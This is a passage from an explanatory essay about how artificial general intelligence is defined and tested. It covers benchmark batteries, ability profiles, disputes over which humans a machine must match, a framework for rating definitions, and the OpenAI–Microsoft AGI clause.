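(0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21

Most of the apparent link is gone. These numbers are invented, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores in this way are often proxies for model size. Better training methods are another possible common cause. Ho and colleagues estimated that training methods became about six times more efficient each year, so a newer model would tend to beat an older one on most benchmarks even with the same compute.

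A small correlation after holding compute constant would not prove that the tasks share no underlying ability. Extra compute might improve law and physics by improving one general skill that both depend on, in which case holding compute constant would also shrink the correlation. To test for such a skill, researchers would have to train a model on one kind of task and see whether it improves at others. Physical Intelligence has run something close to this experiment. Its robots learned new tasks far better after training on other robot tasks than after training on language and images alone.

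### Profiles of ability and workplace tasks

A study by Prunty and colleagues, which came out in August 2026, builds on the idea that several numbers might predict success on new tasks better than one. They compare it to high jumping, where a coach can judge an athlete's next jump better by knowing that the athlete can clear two metres than by knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of all bars so far.

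The researchers first had two language models rate how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions demanded of 18 mental abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. They dropped two abilities because the ratings disagreed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight because difficult questions tend to demand several abilities at once, and they could not separate those abilities using the data. They then used a statistical model to estimate the level of six Google and OpenAI systems on each of the eight from the questions each system got right.

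For the other half of the study, the researchers surveyed employees about what their work requires. After removing poor responses, they had answers from 410 people in six broad kinds of work, from warehousing to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, the employee designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its abilities, weighted by those points, so that a serious weakness counts heavily.

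All six systems were strongest at factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest at planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight). Scores differed much more between abilities than between systems. This makes it harder to infer general intelligence from a battery that mostly tests knowledge, since systems that scored high on knowledge did poorly on questions about objects.

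Yet Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities. The study's design explains at least part of this result, which makes it weaker evidence of a general factor than it looks. Employees gave many of their points to planning, knowledge, memory and language for every activity, so the rankings could not change much from one activity to another. The questions were also mostly text, and the systems worked without the extra software and tools that companies usually give them.

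When the method in Prunty and colleagues' study compared two systems' suitability, it put them in the right order 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The pairs came from 20 simulated systems whose abilities the researchers had set themselves, and they generated the simulated answers using the same assumptions they later used to analyse them. This shows that the method can recover an ability profile when its assumptions are true, but the researchers have not yet checked it against real work. They describe the suitability scores as a way to choose tasks for a trial, not as odds of success.

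They also raise a difficulty that better data would not remove. The employees described what a job demands of a person, but a machine may do the same job differently. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and practised routines, whereas a language model may write the same program by matching patterns in its training data.

### Equal scores, different abilities

Such differences can break what psychologists call measurement invariance. A test has this property for two groups if people of equal ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. A mathematics question about cricket lacks it for English and American children, because some American children will lose marks for not knowing what an over is.

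Suppose a person and a language model both score 80% on an exam. The person worked out 80% of the answers. The model had seen half the questions during training and remembered the answers, and it worked out 60% of the rest:

- The person's score = ability = 80%
- The model's score = 50% + (0.5 × ability) = 50% + (0.5 × 60%) = 80%

The scores match even though the abilities differ. The model's score also responds less to improvement, rising by only five points when its ability rises by ten. An examiner who knew that the exam was invariant could read the model's ability directly from its score, but would otherwise need a new set of questions.

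Evidence that a test works for people doesn't automatically apply to machines. An admissions exam may predict students' grades well, but researchers established that by following students, and the result depends on how students come to do well in exams and on everything else they have in common. Prunty and colleagues give the example of tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want. These tests are short, and they or close variants often appear in training data, so a model can pass by recognising a familiar puzzle and then fail in a situation that doesn't resemble one.

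A program that hasn't memorised a test's answers can still do well on the test and fail at other tasks. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that a speech-recognition program may score within a few percentage points of people and still fail to understand speech in other contexts. A person who can transcribe a clear recording can usually also follow a conversation in a noisy pub, but the program may have learned only from clear recordings.

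A test can suit both people and machines, and one sign that it does would be that the same questions are hard for both. But each new test needs this check, which may have to be repeated for a new model.

### Tasks that fell without general intelligence

Several tasks, of which chess is the classic example, once looked as though only a generally intelligent machine could do them. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue played by examining about 200 million positions a second. It had been natural to expect that a machine would have to learn, plan and remember, because people become good at chess that way.

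Chess skill is a weak guide to other abilities, even among people. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne et al., 2016) combined many studies and found an average correlation of about 0.24, or roughly 6% of the variance. Early researchers were probably impressed by how much intelligence chess seems to require.

The Winograd schemas seemed a better choice because they depend on everyday knowledge. Scientific American gives the example of a large ball that crashed right through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Readers know at once that "it" is the table, but only because they know something about Styrofoam. The article called this combination of language and knowledge "far out of reach for machines" when Nuance was offering a $25,000 prize for achieving it.

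*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Marcus, Davis and others, reports that several systems had passed the contest's 90% mark by 2019. They were language models with extra training on similar sentences. Some could fill in a missing word but couldn't hold a conversation. Their success also didn't fully carry over to other problems of the same kind. Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) created roughly 44,000 new problems for *WinoGrande* and removed many that a machine could solve from accidental clues in the wording. The best system scored 79%, compared with 94% for people, although the same type of model could score 90% on the original set.

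A test designer worried about this can combine several very different tasks in the hope that no shortcut will work for all of them. Metaculus has tried this with a second set of tasks, which is easier than the set that includes the model Ferrari.

### The "weakly general" battery

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters when a single unified system would meet four criteria that a typical college-educated person could meet easily. The table shows how close AI had come to each by early 2026.

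| Criterion | Progress |
|---|---|
| Pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won silver in the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs | GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games in 2025 |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, and newer models are stronger |
| Match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | GPT-4 reached about the 89th percentile in 2023 |
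| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play | Reportedly unmet |

Blockchain News reported that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted all the criteria except the Atari game as met. That tally may be generous, because the question also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, and a company that trains its model on much of the web would struggle to show this.

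Montezuma's Revenge is hard to learn by trial and error because the player must climb, jump and fetch a key before earning any points. In 2020, Google DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on it and 56 other Atari games. But Agent57 practised for billions of frames, far more than the roughly 22 million in 100 hours of play at 60 frames a second. It also could not do the other three tasks. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, because GPT-3 and Agent57 were both surprisingly general. Strictly, they don't satisfy the question because they were two separate systems.

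The Atari game looks much easier for the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours at a cost of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. It could probably learn Montezuma's Revenge within the limit, helped by any guides to the game in its training data. But nobody appears to have tested one model on all four tasks under the stated conditions, so the battery is best described as within reach but not formally passed.

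### Does one system that passes unlike tasks have to be general?

In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) warned of a 10% chance of AGI in 2026, based on forecasts that included those for the Metaculus batteries. In January 2026, a commenter called fergusq replied that the batteries were a poor definition of AGI because, apart from the Turing test, they consisted of narrow tasks, and nothing suggested that a system that could do them would be good at anything else. Fergusq added that a company might even build such a system for the publicity.

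Colbourn answered that the tasks were deliberately different from one another. The question requires a single system to do them all, not a set of specialised programs "cobbled together". Any system that could do this would be general enough to do many other things.

As fergusq pointed out, the rule doesn't say how the system may be trained. Engineers could give GPT-5 extra training on exam questions, Winograd sentences and the Atari game. The result would satisfy the rule because it would be one neural network with no separable parts, but the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. It could also practise on very similar games before its 100 hours began. Colbourn accepted the point but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this, although it was probably already possible.

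Each of them was right about a different question. fergusq has the better argument about what the rules guarantee. The worry is realistic, because engineers gave the Winograd systems of 2019 extra training on one kind of sentence, and those systems passed without much breadth. Putting four such skills into one network would still not give it much breadth. Some forecasters have the same doubt about the harder battery. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet it would not be general enough to be called AGI, though only about seven people had traded.

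What has happened so far gives Colbourn more support. The models that came to meet most of the weaker battery were general-purpose language models that had not been built for it, and they could also write software, summarise contracts and plan a trip. Someone who learned in 2020 that a single model would one day pass the Turing test and the SAT criterion, without special preparation for either, would have been right to expect it to do many other things.

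But Colbourn also claimed that the tasks indicate human-level ability at almost every kind of work, and results so far count against this. GPT-5 was already strong at mathematics exams when it could complete only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In the spring of 2026, soon after Mollick's tally, GPT-5.5 scored under 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These models had not passed the whole battery, so their results don't refute a claim about a system that has. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, might pass it. If it can learn the Atari game as well, its trouble with dishwashers and laundry will be a direct counterexample to Colbourn's claim.

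The training history therefore matters as much as the score. Passing the battery is good evidence of wider ability if nobody prepared the model for it, but weak evidence if the model was tuned for months on those four tasks. Testers can't distinguish these cases using the single-system rule. They would need to know what the developers trained the model on, which companies seldom disclose, or add tasks that the developers did not expect.

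Even then, the evidence is strongest for tasks that resemble the ones in the test. When GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it a genuine advance but expected plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks and the best results where answers are easy to check. Minecraft, though still a game, is much more open-ended than ARC-AGI-3's levels and has no fixed route to follow. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, the model got further in Minecraft than any earlier AI system during a 141-hour test, but spent several hours growing potatoes after a monster blew it up.

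## Why people do not agree on which tasks count

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

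Others disagreed about the same model, Astra. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), expected it to fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. ARC Prize had just given Astra a near-perfect score and still didn't call it AGI. They disagreed about which tasks matter and which humans a machine has to match, not about the scores.

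### Which humans?

Calling a machine "as able as a human" could mean at least four things. One hypothetical system writes in 100 languages, each about as well as an ordinary native speaker.

| Standard | What it demands of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | One or two languages, written competently | Pass |
| A well-educated adult | Two or three languages, one of them written very well | Unclear: many more languages, but perhaps worse prose |
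| The best expert in each field | Prose as good as the best living writer's in each language | Fail |
| Humanity together | All of the roughly 7,000 languages that people use | Fail: about 6,900 are missing |

The system is the same in every row. No person would pass either of the last two standards, a common complaint about AGI criteria. Humans are the usual example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes nearly all of them seems to describe something else. Few people, if any, could do half of all existing occupations as well as those who work in them, but a machine must do even better than that to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter.

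People who prefer a demanding standard reply that most of what we hope for or fear from AGI, such as new medicines and new weapons, comes from abilities that most people lack. That is a good reason to watch for a machine with expert abilities, but a weaker reason to wait for one before calling any machine "general". Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* explains that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that the first large language models were general but barely articulate. An expert standard combines the two dimensions, so someone who hears that a system is "not AGI yet" can't tell whether it is too narrow or just not good enough.

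One compromise is to compare the machine with what an average adult could do after, say, a month of suitable training. That would include working in a call centre but not winning a Nobel Prize. This seems the fairest reading of "general", though testers would have to train some people to find out what they can learn.

ARC Prize uses two standards. It scores its games against the median person, a standard Astra has already beaten. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By that definition, Astra would also have to be able to learn surgery, sheep shearing and stand-up comedy. The definition is still ambiguous, because "a human" could mean a typical person or anyone who has ever lived.

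### Moving the goalposts in both directions

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of changing the criteria once machines meet them. Musser describes how the field changed its criteria to keep machines and humans distinct after machines won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared.

Sceptics make the opposite accusation. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), AGI at first meant a computer that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind software, most people in the field narrowed this to tasks that a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" ones. Science News dates the term to the mid-20th century, which seems too early, since *AGI is what you want it to be*, a 2024 article in the Interconnects newsletter,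 cites a use by Mark Gubrud in 1997. The oldest of these meanings probably described the goal of human-level AI before anyone called it AGI. The Interconnects article also dismisses the furniture test as "more about robotics than it is about intelligence".

Both accusations are partly right, but revising a list isn't always wrong. Doctors stop using a blood test if it keeps coming back positive for healthy people. Deep Blue was a similar false positive, because it won at chess and could do nothing else. People can justify dropping chess by saying what Deep Blue lacked. But dropping a task only because a machine has done it evades the question, since no machine could ever pass a test revised that way.

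The same distinction applies to physical tasks. Leaving them out because people who can't use their hands are still intelligent is a correction, and that reason will hold however good robots become. The same edit is an evasion when someone makes it because robots are bad at those tasks.

Outsiders can check whether a test designer applies a reason consistently, even if they can't know the designer's motives. For example, a designer who excludes cooking because hands are only equipment shouldn't award points for drawing circles quickly with a mouse.

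They can also look at the procedure. Aguilera Briones asks whether the designers fixed the threshold before they knew the results, kept a record of changes, left old results interpretable and applied new rules only to later results. ARC Prize does well on the first criterion. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so its refusal to declare AGI in September was consistent with a position it had already stated. It does less well on keeping old results interpretable, because a score on one version of its benchmark isn't directly comparable with a score on the next.

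### Choosing tasks as a value judgement

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that no procedure could make the choice of tasks neutral. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that, like "healthy", it both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly calling it good or desirable, so anyone who decides what counts as intelligent also has to decide which behaviour is worth having. Defining AGI involves a second value judgement, about which machines are worth building.

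The tasks people choose can reflect very different values. OpenAI's charter emphasises paid work. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also wanted to include tasks that people value for other reasons, even if these are harder to measure. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Interconnects rated this test the best of those it reviewed because it is ambitious and easy to interpret. But a devoted nurse would almost certainly fail it, and a system could pass by finding one profitable trading trick.

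Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a similar criticism of OpenAI's definition after Astra's release. She told Information Age that the definition puts productivity above care, responsibility and ethical judgement, and asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

Values guide the choice of tasks, but people with different values can still agree on some of them. Doctors disagree about whether baldness is a medical problem, but they agree that a burst appendix is one. Similarly, almost any list that people would seriously defend requires a system to remember yesterday's instructions and recover from a mistake. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which counts against it whether we care most about paid work, scholarship or looking after children.

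This reply is strongest for systems with obvious gaps. Once a system can do every task the lists share, whether it counts as generally intelligent depends on tasks that only some lists include, such as cooking, and values matter much more.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want designers to state their values openly and let more people help choose how AGI is defined. They don't conclude that people should stop defining it. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that if value judgements disqualified a framework, they would disqualify every public standard. A food safety limit, for example, reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, but it is still useful.

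### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that the "general intelligence" in AGI is a meaningless idea. If he is right, no list of tasks could represent it. He accepts the general factor *g* from human testing, but compares it to horsepower, which is a useful measure of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves.

Pinker defines intelligence roughly as using information to reach a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic can be clever for a team trying to win and stupid for a team bribed to lose. By this definition, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and no single algorithm could work well for all of them. In 2022 Pinker expected engineers to keep building better specialised devices, and saw no reason to care whether the best self-driving car could also babysit well.

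That forecast has not held up well. In a demonstration that Axios describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling other jobs, including booking a tennis court. "General" is a reasonable word for whatever lets one system do all this. Agüera y Arcas's explanation is that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system trained to do it becomes able to attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Pinker's own comparison also supports the other side. Drivers can compare cars by horsepower without knowing how engines work, and testers could likewise measure how many kinds of goal a system can reach without finding a single mechanism behind them.

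This reply preserves the idea of generality by making it a matter of degree, but it sets no threshold for calling a system "general". Pinker is also right that nothing can reach every goal, so somebody still has to choose the goals.

### A framework for rating definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a way to judge whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five questions:

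- Could competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth, either across areas fixed in advance or on tasks the system was not prepared for?
- Does it say whether the system must set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- Does it say exactly which humans, or what other standard, the system must match?
- Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

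| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on goals | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks's ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

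A sixth position is that no single shared definition is available or even desirable. It sets no threshold to rate, so its only rating is a low one for testability.

The first definition most easily supports a claim that AGI has arrived. It gets the worst ratings mainly because the person making the claim can choose both the tasks and the humans. No definition gets a high rating for stability.

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat a financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong, but a company that profits from declaring AGI shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own model qualifies.

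The high testability rating for Hendrycks's list of abilities looks generous, since two graders may score the same model differently. The ratings are also based on the assumption that people want a definition to settle disputes. A regulator who wants early warning of danger might prefer a definition that sometimes raises a false alarm.

The framework's conclusions about actual systems are already out of date. Aguilera Briones cited the top score in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, 24%, as evidence that AI fell short on learning efficiency. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the next competition scored 91.25%. The ratings of the definitions could stay the same, but anyone applying the framework now would need new evidence.

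### What depends on the answer

For several years, a large business deal between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on what counted as AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording of the clause from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a more precise definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter.

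Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A narrow product could meet that condition if it sold well enough. A machine with every human ability could be too expensive to run to make that much profit.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a different arrangement, in which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel verified AGI, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would end. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 either way. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would use.

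The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged, but in April they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and that its licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Aguilera Briones is more cautious because the public documents don't show whether the panel still has any role or why the companies changed the terms.

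Interconnects predicted in 2024 that a judge or jury would have to define AGI because of this deal. Instead, the companies made the definition matter much less. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, with money at stake.

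Forecasts also depend on wording, even when two milestones sound almost the same. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Aguilera Briones reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

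An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps the researchers thought of short exercises when they read "task" and of everything a nurse does in a year when they read "occupation". The two Metaculus forecasts, which were about six years apart in October 2025, at least described different sets of tasks. A government deciding how soon to retrain its workforce could reach opposite conclusions from the answers to the two AI Impacts questions, even though both were in the same survey.

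### Agreeing on a test without sharing a definition

People who will never agree on what AGI means can still agree on a test for a particular purpose. Bettors do this by fixing a list of tasks in advance. Neither side can then change the tasks after seeing the results, but both are stuck with any mistakes in the list. It is better to keep using the old list and start a new one beside it, as Metaculus did when Barnett came to think the model-car question was out of date. Both sides must also accept the list before it can be fixed, and Musk never accepted Marcus's list.

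Another way is to let opponents choose the tasks. Walsh could list a hundred things that an eight-year-old can do, and OpenAI could try them all. This would be persuasive because nobody could accuse Walsh of picking tasks that favor the machine.

The rules would have to allow for human error, however. Someone who fails 2% of ordinary tasks has about a 13% chance of completing a hundred without a failure (0.98¹⁰⁰). If one failure were enough to reject the machine, most people would fail too. A fairer rule would give the same tasks to some eight-year-olds and require the machine to fail no more often than they do. Walsh would also have to say beforehand what a pass would prove, or people would go on arguing about it after the test.

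A panel can handle cases that written rules don't cover, which is why Marcus and Brundage planned to rely on judges. But people who disagree about AGI will probably also disagree about who should sit on the panel. The standard solution in arbitration is for each side to pick one member and for those two to pick a third. The panel also needs a written standard to apply, because otherwise its verdict would mostly reflect what its three members think AGI means.

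The remaining option is to report a system's profile of abilities without deciding whether it is an AGI. Brockman and Walsh could both accept that Astra is excellent at unfamiliar games and poor at pouring liquid into a cup, even if they disagree about what to call it. Contracts and safety rules often need a yes or no, but they can get one by referring to the specific ability that matters. For example, a landlord deciding whether to allow a cooking robot needs to know whether it turns off the gas.

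OpenAI already does something like this for hacking. Axios reports that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It didn't have to decide first whether Astra was an AGI. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided that its own model had reached it, so the questions in Aguilera Briones's audit apply too.
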